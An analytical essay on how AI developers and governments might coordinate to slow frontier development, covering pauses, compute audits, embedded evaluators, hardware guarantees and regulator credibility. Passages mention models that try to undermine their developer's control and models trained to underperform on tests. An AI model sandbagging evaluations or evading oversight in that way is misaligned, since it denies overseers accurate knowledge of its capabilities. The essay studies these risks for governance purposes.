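In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause only if a model fails. Its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would study the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. The companies might do this voluntarily, under a contract, through a shared auditor, or because the law requires it.

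The collective pause protects a developer that reports bad news, because its rivals have to stop too. If it had to stop alone, they would have time to overtake it.

However, the temptation to cheat is greatest just as the pause begins, because the company whose model failed may have the most powerful system in the world and knows that its rivals have stopped. Developers would also have a reason not to search hard for capabilities that would halt their work, so the agreement would have to specify the tests and who runs them. Competition law is another obstacle to this kind of private contract.

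The four kinds of limit affect rivals differently:

| Limit | Effect on the leader's advantage | What builds up while it lasts | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity cap | Followers catch up | Unused research methods | Improve models after pretraining |
| Waiting period | Grows more slowly | Models ready to use when the wait ends | Take many small steps, or call the work safety research |
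| Share of computing power | Stays roughly in proportion | Extra chips and better algorithms | Disguise research as customer service |
| Coordinated pause | Stays the same in months | A dangerous model that already exists | Avoid tests that might fail |

### Setting the level, the length and the exit

Neither main proposal gives a number for the capability level at which developers must stop. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency. Leaving the number until later helps parties agree in principle, but it postpones the argument until one of them is close to the limit and knows exactly how a given number would affect it. Parties would find it easier to agree on a number now, while they are less sure whom a particular limit will hurt.

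The AI Futures Project would ideally set the level by risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an irreversible disaster, and the government might allow a risk of about 1 per cent a month. A company could then go faster if it made its systems safer. But the estimates would depend on judgement, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. A government could also use a harsh estimate to punish a company it disliked, which is harder if every company is held to the same share of computing power.

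How long a limit can last depends largely on who hasn't signed. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the Americans halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. An agreement among American companies alone could therefore hold for about a year before the companies began to worry about being overtaken. Its terms should specify what evidence of foreign progress would loosen the limit, so that no company can use a rumour as an excuse to break it.

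Common Dreams reports that a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A permanent ban avoids the problem of an approaching end date, but it needs the support of countries that could otherwise build the same systems without American competition.

An agreement with a fixed end date gives each party a reason to leave shortly before the others do. The advantage of leaving early depends on how much restraint ends at once. If a developer could raise its research share from 20 to 66 per cent on the final day, leaving three months early would put its share 46 percentage points above its rivals' for that time. If the limit rose in four equal quarterly steps, staying one step ahead would give it a lead of only 11.5 points. The parties could also agree that restraint continues unless they vote to relax it, and that any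 party that leaves must give notice and let outsiders keep monitoring it until the notice period ends.

When to start pacing is just as contentious. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing makes sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all support a moderate trial. A trial would at least show whether the companies can agree on what counts as research before they have much at stake in the answer.

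### Promises that bind only if rivals make them too

A developer can protect itself by promising to hold back only if its rivals do. Suppose developer B will either copy what A does or race regardless, and both can see immediately what the other is doing. With the payoffs from the earlier games, A gets:

| A's policy | B copies A | B races regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back regardless | 50 | 0 |
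| Hold back only if B does | 50 | 20 |
| Race | 20 | 20 |

The conditional promise is never worse than either alternative. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma as well as the stag hunt, because a party that starts racing loses its rival's restraint immediately, so it never gets the reward for racing alone.

A promise that binds a company only if its rivals also join is weak evidence of good faith, because a company that expects at least one rival to refuse can sign without giving anything up. The more rivals the promise depends on, the less likely it is to take effect. If five other developers must join and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five join is about one in three.

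Anthropic's June 2026 statement on slowing down drew this criticism. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* said the statement applied only if every rival slowed down too, and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That assumes a rival will always refuse, which nobody has tested with a concrete proposal and a date. But the complaint about the incentive is sound, because Anthropic could make such a statement without slowing down. Anthropic's later delay in training a new model did not depend on what its rivals did.

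Two sincere companies can also fail to slow down if each promises to do so once the other has. Both can keep their word and go on racing. The promises need a common starting date, or a third party that collects signatures and announces when there are enough.

The number of ratifications a treaty requires can affect whether and when it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries and is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that accounted for two-thirds of consumption, and it took effect in January 1989. An AI agreement could start once the developers with most of the world's frontier computing power had signed. The drafter should require a particular company's signature only if that company could overtake the others before the agreement ended.

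A promise can instead take effect immediately and lapse if a rival is found racing. OpenAI's 2025 clause about loosening its safeguards works roughly this way. Suppose the stag hunt repeats every quarter for a year, and a developer that holds back alone notices after one quarter and starts racing. A developer that starts by holding back gets 200 over the year if its rival does the same and 60 if its rival races. A developer that races from the start gets 100 if its rival starts by holding back and 80 if its rival races too. Holding back at the start is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the rival will do the same, compared with two in three when the game is played only once. Faster detection would lower the risk further, but these figures hold only if one quarter of racing alone doesn't put a developer permanently ahead.

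Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone who mattered. If he would, a drafter should concentrate on bringing in the missing parties. If he would still refuse, because he values AI's benefits and thinks Anthropic can build it safely, no promise from a rival would change his mind, and the agreement should aim for something short of a pause.

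### Paying laggards to stay out

A leader might also give laggards some of its discoveries so that they have less reason to race. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model this strategy in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't divert it to weapons.

An example with invented numbers shows how sharing the prize could work without inspection. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and racing costs the laggard 5 and gives it a 20 per cent chance of winning. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 70 per cent if both race and 90 per cent if the laggard stays out. Without sharing, the laggard gets nothing by staying out and 9 on average by racing, so it races. The leader can then expect 56.

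Now suppose the leader shares discoveries worth 30, which lowers its own payoff, and the laggard keeps them whatever it does next. Staying out is then worth 27 to the laggard, more than the 25.8 it could expect from secretly racing, because it already has much of what it would be racing for and racing might destroy that too. The leader can expect 63. Both are better off, and nobody has to inspect the laggard because it no longer wants to race.

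Inspection would still let the leader share less. If the leader could detect racing immediately and take back the benefits, it would need to share only 10. Without inspection, it must share at least 26.5, and it won't share more than about 38, because beyond that it would do better to race.

The deal works only if racing makes catastrophe significantly more likely and the gift does not help the laggard win the race. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe were 90 per cent whether or not they raced, the laggard would want at least 72 and the leader would offer at most 20. If the shared discoveries raised the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent, the leader would have to give 39, slightly more than it would be willing to.

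A leader in AI should therefore share new medicines, revenue or computing services before it shares training methods. Even access to its best model carries some risk, since a laggard could train its own system on the model's answers. The leader should hand over much of the benefit early, as with any compensation to a declining side.

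## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Rivals can deter cheating by threatening to race again only if they find out about it in time. The repeated-game test assumed that a developer that cheats earns the higher payoff, D, for one period before the others respond. Suppose they need *k* periods to find the breach instead. The cheat then earns D in each of those periods and N, its payoff in an open race, in every period afterwards. Complying is at least as good when

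δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With the payoffs used earlier (C = 3, D = 5 and N = 1), the right-hand side is 0.5. A developer whose discount factor is 0.9 a month values a payoff six months away at 0.53 of one today, and a payoff seven months away at 0.48. Its rivals therefore have six months to catch it cheating.

A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 a month is very impatient, valuing a payoff a year away at only 28 per cent of one today. It might be short of money or expect the race to end soon. At 0.97 a month, rivals would have 22 months. But at 0.9 they would have only one month if cheating also improved a developer's chance of winning a large prize, as in the earlier example with D = 15.

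The time real inspectors take to find a breach varies. Suppose they have the same chance of finding it each month. At δ = 0.9, a chance of one in nine is enough to make complying the better choice, so inspectors can deter a breach even if they would miss it in most months. When D is 15, a chance of two in three is enough.

All of this assumes that rivals can still hurt the cheat when they catch it, which they can't if it already has a decisive lead. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long a developer would need to gain such a lead. Suppose an agreement halves the pace of research and one developer secretly continues at full speed. After six months it is ahead by three months of full-speed work, about the gap that now separates the leading American companies. If AI doubled its research speed halfway through, it would be six months ahead. At Anthropic's current pace, which METR put at about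 twice that of a year earlier, six undetected months could bring as much progress as twelve months did in 2025. Drafters should therefore aim for checks that find breaches within weeks.

### The price of letting inspectors in

Rivals may refuse the inspections that would catch a breach in time. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Like Fearon, they start with a puzzle. Arming is expensive, and two states could save the money by agreeing now to the balance of power that their arms race would produce, yet they hardly ever do. In their model, states are deterred from cheating on an arms limit only if the other side is likely enough to notice, so the agreement needs monitoring. But monitoring also reveals information that would help the other side attack. No deal is possible if the least monitoring that deters cheating puts a state in more danger than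 the agreement is worth to it.

Coe and Vaynman trace this trade-off through Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had reason to worry about United Nations inspectors. In December 1998 American and British aircraft began bombing on the day the inspectors left, and American newspapers soon reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi government. The superpowers made little progress for years on limits that needed inspectors on the ground, but in 1972 they agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count.

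These cases fit the theory but don't prove it, because a state that plans to cheat will also claim that inspectors threaten its security. The INF Treaty shows that rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspection. But its inspectors mostly looked at weapons that both sides had agreed to destroy, so what they saw was less useful for an attack.

To add the same trade-off to the monthly example, suppose inspection leaks secrets that lower a developer's payoff by *L* a month while the agreement lasts. The agreement is then worth less to the developer, so deterring cheating requires a higher monthly chance of detection. At δ = 0.9, that chance must be at least 2/[9(2 − *L*)]. The figures below are invented.

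| Who inspects | Monthly chance of finding a breach | Monthly loss from leaks | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the company publishes reports | 5% | 0.1 | 12% |
| An outside reviewer | 25% | 0.8 | 19% |
| A rival's own staff | 60% | 1.8 | over 100% |

Of the three, only the outside reviewer makes the agreement hold. If the reviewer's leaks caused a loss of 1.2 a month instead of 0.8, the chance needed would rise to 28 per cent, and none of the three would work.

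AI developers have several kinds of secret to protect, and an inspector might need each for a different reason.

| Secret | Why an inspector might need it | What exposure could cost | A way to expose less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To confirm that the model under test is the one in use | A thief could run the model without paying to train it | Test the model where its owner keeps it |
| Algorithms | To tell capabilities research from other work | An inspector can remember a method and cannot give it back | Have a third party read a sample of the code |
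| Data centre locations | To count the chips | A hostile state could sabotage or attack the site | Put cameras at declared sites, or let chips report a rough position |

Algorithms are probably the hardest to protect, because an inspector often has to understand a piece of research to classify it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that extensive transparency between states could speed up technology transfer and make the race worse.

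### Auditing computing power

An agreement that caps the share of computing power spent on capabilities research needs someone to measure that share. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips, recording how many chip-hours it took, who ran it, and which model, data or code it used. The company would then classify the jobs, using AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals.

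Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research. Projects using more computing power would be more likely to appear. If a disguised project used 10 per cent of the computing power in that category, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including it. If it used only 1 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent in one disclosure but 98 per cent over six months. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research, which takes more than reading the company's description.

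Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even when a company has strong reasons to cheat. That figure is an estimate for a proposal and does not come from a trial. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, a company with a cap of 20 per cent might actually use 26 per cent for capabilities research, nearly a third more than it agreed to. To keep actual use to 20 per cent, the agreement would have to set the cap at 14 per cent. But a company could not hide a return to 66 per cent, the share used by a developer that isn't pacing. Rivals should also tolerate discrepancies within the margin, or honest mistakes will keep setting off races.

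The main weaknesses are computing power that never enters the logs and research that a company records as something else. Even honest companies may count computing power differently. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, find that technical ambiguities leave loopholes, and propose seven principles for a common standard. A developer might also split a large job so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably detect this. A developer that owns its data centres has no independent provider, so an auditor would need the data that a cloud provider would have.

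Companies could start logging before anyone settles these questions. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that auditors begin with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they are capabilities research. Dean and Larsen would eventually have companies report the figures in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real penalties. They expect chief executives to check their own companies more carefully if they are liable for false figures. Even a perfect compute audit would miss progress from better algorithms.

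### Evaluators inside the companies

People who work inside a company can see more than its logs show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This limitation matters even more for an agreement on pace, which a developer could break with a model it never releases.

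The evaluators that Anthropic promised in September have started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. Apollo did not say when its team would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The table draws on the evaluators' own announcements, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

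| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space and internal access; no access to model architecture or customer data |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Six staff for four months |
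| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitors | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture bad behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, NDTV reports, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. OpenAI's terms are tighter. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that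 it may explain these limits in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. (Mowshowitz is the blogger cited earlier as thezvi.)

These assignments concern safety, and none involves checking whether a company has kept to a limit on pace. The best evidence that evaluators could do so is METR's review of Anthropic's acceleration, which was separate from its embedded work and drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning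 threshold. Readers could not have checked this from the public report alone. METR published about twelve weeks after it began receiving data, which would meet a six-month deadline but not a one-month one.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also arose in the review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

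Redactions would do less harm in an agreement, because rivals mainly need to know whether a company stayed within the limit. An evaluator they trust can tell them that without publishing its reasons. It helps if all the companies use the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. But an evaluator that knows every leading company's secrets is an obvious target for spies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, which include sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and referring to unreleased models by codename.

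Rivals will also ask who pays the evaluator. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators argued against commercial ties of that kind. Each company also currently picks its own evaluators. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who told the Associated Press that such auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settled and published the details. An agreement could let the signatories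 choose an evaluator jointly and pay it from a common fund.

### Guarantees built into chips

Rival states may not trust any evaluator, so Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out. This guarantee processor could certify, for example, that training a model had used less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing the exact amount or how the training worked. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret key that makes the certificates believable.

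In the monthly example, such a chip might raise the chance of detection while leaking almost nothing. It could also enforce a rule by blocking large training jobs that lack a licence, or by shutting down if its owner skipped a required update.

A state would have to be sure that its rival had not hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000, and a 99 per cent chance with a batch of 5,000.

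These chips can't verify work done on other chips, so an agreement would need to account for the large stock of those already made. They are also better for certifying how much computing power a model used than how capable it is, because a developer could train a model to underperform on tests. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible but expect early versions to involve compromises on security.

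### Watching another country's data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys how one state could check another's compliance. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because a state could hide a training run by spreading it over many smaller sites. Tracking is easier because few companies make advanced chips.

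Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are being used for. A data centre could keep a register of its computing jobs, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check that the register was accurate. But they would need a computing facility that both states trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Restricting how much data can pass between groups of chips would reveal less, because inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

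*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments might need about a year to put related restrictions in place, and guesses that developers would then need at least another year to find a way round them. AI that sped up research could let developers do so sooner, so it would help governments to start building the system before they sign an agreement.

AI Frontiers considers verification ready for a slowdown now, while Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they survey need years of research first. They disagree less than this suggests, because Scher and Thiergart also think that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But the methods that are ready tend to expose the most secrets, and those that would protect secrets better still need work. States that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to reveal more than states that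 could wait.

Some sources of evidence need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work well for many kinds of claim. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for violations, as they do with nuclear weapons. But an agency that finds a violation may be reluctant to show its evidence, because that could reveal how the agency got it.

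### Leaving in the open

If rivals could detect a breach instantly, *k* would be zero and the left-hand side of the condition would be 1. A developer that preferred the agreement to an open race would then gain nothing by cheating secretly. Verification can therefore save an agreement between parties that are willing to comply but doubt that others are complying.

Verification does not help once a party would rather race. Suppose a developer pulls so far ahead that an open race is worth 3.5 a month to it, while the agreement is worth only 3. The right-hand side of the condition becomes 2/1.5, or about 1.33, which the left-hand side cannot reach however quickly rivals detect a breach. The developer does not need to cheat in secret because it can leave, as Japan left the naval treaties. Until it leaves, its logs could look exactly like those of a developer that intends to stay.

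If chips needed several states' approval for each large training run, leaving an agreement would be harder, because a state that withdrew could no longer use them for such runs. It would first have to defeat the safeguards or build up a supply of other chips, which would give its rivals time to respond if their inspectors noticed the preparations.

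## Whether a regulator can enforce the deal and keep its own word

A developer that would rather race can leave an agreement with its rivals more easily than it can avoid the law. If a regulator's penalties are large enough, the developer complies anyway, and its rivals no longer need to trust it.

### What a penalty changes

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a developer's payoff from racing was 10 higher than from holding back if its rival held back, and 20 higher if its rival raced. If a regulator fines any developer that races, the deterrent is the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

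Once the expected fine passes 10, a developer does better by holding back if its rival does too, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Trust still matters, because with an expected fine of 15, for example, a developer holds back only if it sees at least a 50 per cent chance that its rival will too. Above 20, holding back is best whatever the rival does. A regulator that catches half of all violations would need to set the fine above 40 to bring the expected fine above 20.

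### Punishing broken promises, or all risk-taking

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) argues for punishing only those who promised to be careful and weren't, rather than everyone who takes risks.

In their model, teams race in pairs through a series of development steps towards a large prize. Taking precautions costs money and slows a team down. A team that skips them moves faster, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it gained. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. When a reckless team is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

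| Chance of disaster | What teams end up doing without sanctions | What would earn the teams more |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 33% | Skip precautions | Skipping precautions |
| About 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Taking precautions |
| Above about 78% | Take precautions | Taking precautions |

A regulator is needed only in the middle range. At a 60 per cent risk, the paper's formulas give two careful teams a payoff of about 51 each per step, and two reckless teams 31 each. If only one team is reckless, it gets 61 and the careful team gets less than 1, so the game is almost the same prisoner's dilemma as before.

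A regulator that punished all risk-taking would help in the middle range, but in the lowest range it could also prevent risks that the teams are better off taking. It could avoid this if it knew how dangerous the technology was, but nobody knows this when a technology is new.

Han and colleagues instead let each team offer to commit to safety before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team then breaks it, its rival or an outside institution slows that team down. A team that openly refuses to pledge goes unpunished, but it gains little, because a rival that is willing to pledge also skips precautions when the other team won't.

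Under these rules, teams that openly refuse do best when the risk is low. In most of the middle range, teams that pledge, comply and punish cheats do best. At a 60 per cent risk, and for most strengths of punishment, pledges lead to less reckless behaviour than blanket punishment does. This advantage depends on effective sanctions. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams that pledge and then cheat survive.

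The model assumes that violations will be discovered and that someone can still slow a team that has pulled ahead. It also counts only the teams' own earnings. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, two reckless teams together earn about 123 per step, compared with 102 for two careful teams, so recklessness counts as the better outcome. If the disaster also did outsiders harm slightly greater than the value of the whole prize, the careful teams would be better for society. Sanctions for broken promises therefore suit risks that fall mainly on the developers. The case for a rule that developers can't decline is stronger when a catastrophe would kill people who never joined the race.

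### Threats a regulator would not carry out

A penalty deters only if developers expect the regulator to impose it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why they may not. A government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain can announce that it will never build dams there. If people believed this, nobody would build houses there. But people know that once the houses are up, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway. Economists call this policy time-inconsistent because, even if the government's aims never change, the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan to carry out once people have acted.

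In a simple example, a regulator threatens to block any AI model that fails a safety test. A developer earns 6 by building carefully. If it builds hastily, it earns 10 if the model gets through and nothing if the regulator blocks it, so it builds carefully only when it puts the chance of a block above 40 per cent. The developer builds hastily, and the model fails the test. By then banks and the armed forces have planned around the model, and a foreign rival is about to release its own. Blocking the model would cause the country a loss of 8, while letting it through carries an expected harm of 5, so the regulator relents. The developer built hastily because it expected this. If it had believed the threat, it would have built carefully and the regulator would not have had to block anything.

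The regulator can do better by choosing threats it would want to carry out. If it tests a model before anyone depends on it, and customers can keep using the previous one, the harm to the country from a block might be 2 instead of 8. A fine is also easier to impose than a recall because the service keeps running. A regulator that expects to deal with many more models has another reason to be firm, because developers will expect it to relent again if it relents once. This reason disappears if officials believe that the current model will settle the race with a foreign power.

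Kydland and Prescott wanted rules for economic policy that are hard to change, and suggested that Congress could write rules that took effect only after two years, which would leave officials almost no room to improvise. For AI, two years may be too long. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the time Congress takes to act. A law that is slow to amend makes threats credible but may preserve a test that no longer detects the danger. As a compromise, the statute could fix the duty to pass a test and the penalty for failing it, and let an agency update the test.

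American AI policy has been easy to reverse because a president could change it with only a signature. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Seventeen months later, he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

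### Tying the ruler's hands

Rulers have sometimes made their promises more credible by giving up the power to break them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this argument about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late or on worse terms, so few people lent willingly. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could not raise taxes or change the terms of its loans without Parliament, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. These limits on its power over lenders allowed the Crown to borrow more, and the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million nine years later. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

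The main criticism is that the timing doesn't fit. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, and moved more with wars than with changes in institutions. Gregory Clark found no break in the returns on private property around the revolution, which suggests that property was already fairly secure. David Stasavage argued that lenders felt safe mainly when the Whigs, the party closest to them, controlled Parliament. If the critics are right, a new constitution may take a generation to earn lenders' trust, or may earn it only while their allies are in power.

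Similar devices could bind an AI regulator, such as fixed terms for its leaders and a right for developers to appeal to the courts. These protections need to hold even when a president dislikes them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, although a statute limited the grounds for removing them. Developers and foreign governments may therefore doubt that similar protections would hold for an AI regulator.

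### Developers that fear punishment for good behaviour

A regulator can also break its word by being too harsh. In Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, a government encourages invention by promising inventors a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could use it immediately. A developer that tells a regulator about a dangerous flaw faces a similar risk, because once the regulator has the information it needs, it may be tempted to punish the developer.

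Suppose the developer loses 1 if it reports the flaw, because reporting delays its product. If it stays quiet, it has a 20 per cent chance of being found out and losing 12, an average loss of 2.4, so it does better to report. But if officials might later use the report to impose a penalty of 10, the developer does better to stay quiet once the chance of that penalty exceeds 14 per cent.

American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it to NASA within ten days, and the Federal Aviation Administration will then generally not fine them or suspend their licences. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI regulator could likewise promise not to penalise a developer for a failed test that it reports promptly, while keeping heavy penalties for hiding one.

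Developers that slow down also take risks. If a future law based each developer's computing limit on its use the year before, those that had held back would receive less than those that had raced. A government that wants restraint now should promise to base any such limits on use before a pause. Developers have also already been sued over talk of slowing down. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the subscribers treat the chief executives' public support for his proposal as an unlawful agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The complaint doesn't prove there was such an agreement, but companies' lawyers will take it into account when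 they advise on slowing down.

### Capture

In Stasavage's account of England, lenders trusted Parliament partly because people like them ran it. The danger is that companies may likewise trust a regulator because they control it.

A regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms have a large stake in each rule and will pay to influence it, while the public's losses are spread across so many people that few organise against it. The risk is especially high in AI because only a handful of companies understand the most capable systems, and a regulator has to hire from them or rely on what they tell it.

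Complaints of this kind are already common. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from competition law were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few allied companies writing the rules, though Cohere competes with them and so has an interest in the outcome. Secrecy makes such suspicions harder to dispel, because a small developer can't tell whether the rules favour its rivals without reading them. Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* describes an unpublished, voluntary federal framework that emerged from a White House meeting with the largest companies in August.

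Capture is hard to prove, because a rule that protects the public may also burden newcomers. It helps to ask whom the rule burdens most. A limit on the speed of the most capable systems mainly restricts the leaders, whereas a licence with a high fixed cost hurts small companies. Amodei would require testing only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small developers. He would also let the government block models only for four kinds of risk, with safeguards against political favouritism.

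### Who can impose what on whom

The White House Accord, signed on 29 September 2026, has the broadest support of the current instruments but the least force. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalties, names no supervising agency, and doesn't define "independent auditor" or require companies to publish the results. The accord does say that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

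According to CNA (2026), officials and the companies added deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make part of the promise easier to check, since a rival can ask on 1 January which auditor a company has hired. But each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own standards, so it could meet every deadline with a weak audit.

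Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or recall it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, about $67 billion a year, a fine of 3 per cent would be roughly $2 billion. Releasing a model six weeks early might bring in $800 million, on the earlier guess, so a $2 billion fine would deter a breach if the company saw more than a 40 per cent chance of paying it. But the law bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. The law also applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe and much less to those a developer keeps for its own research, which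 is a serious gap for an agreement on pace.

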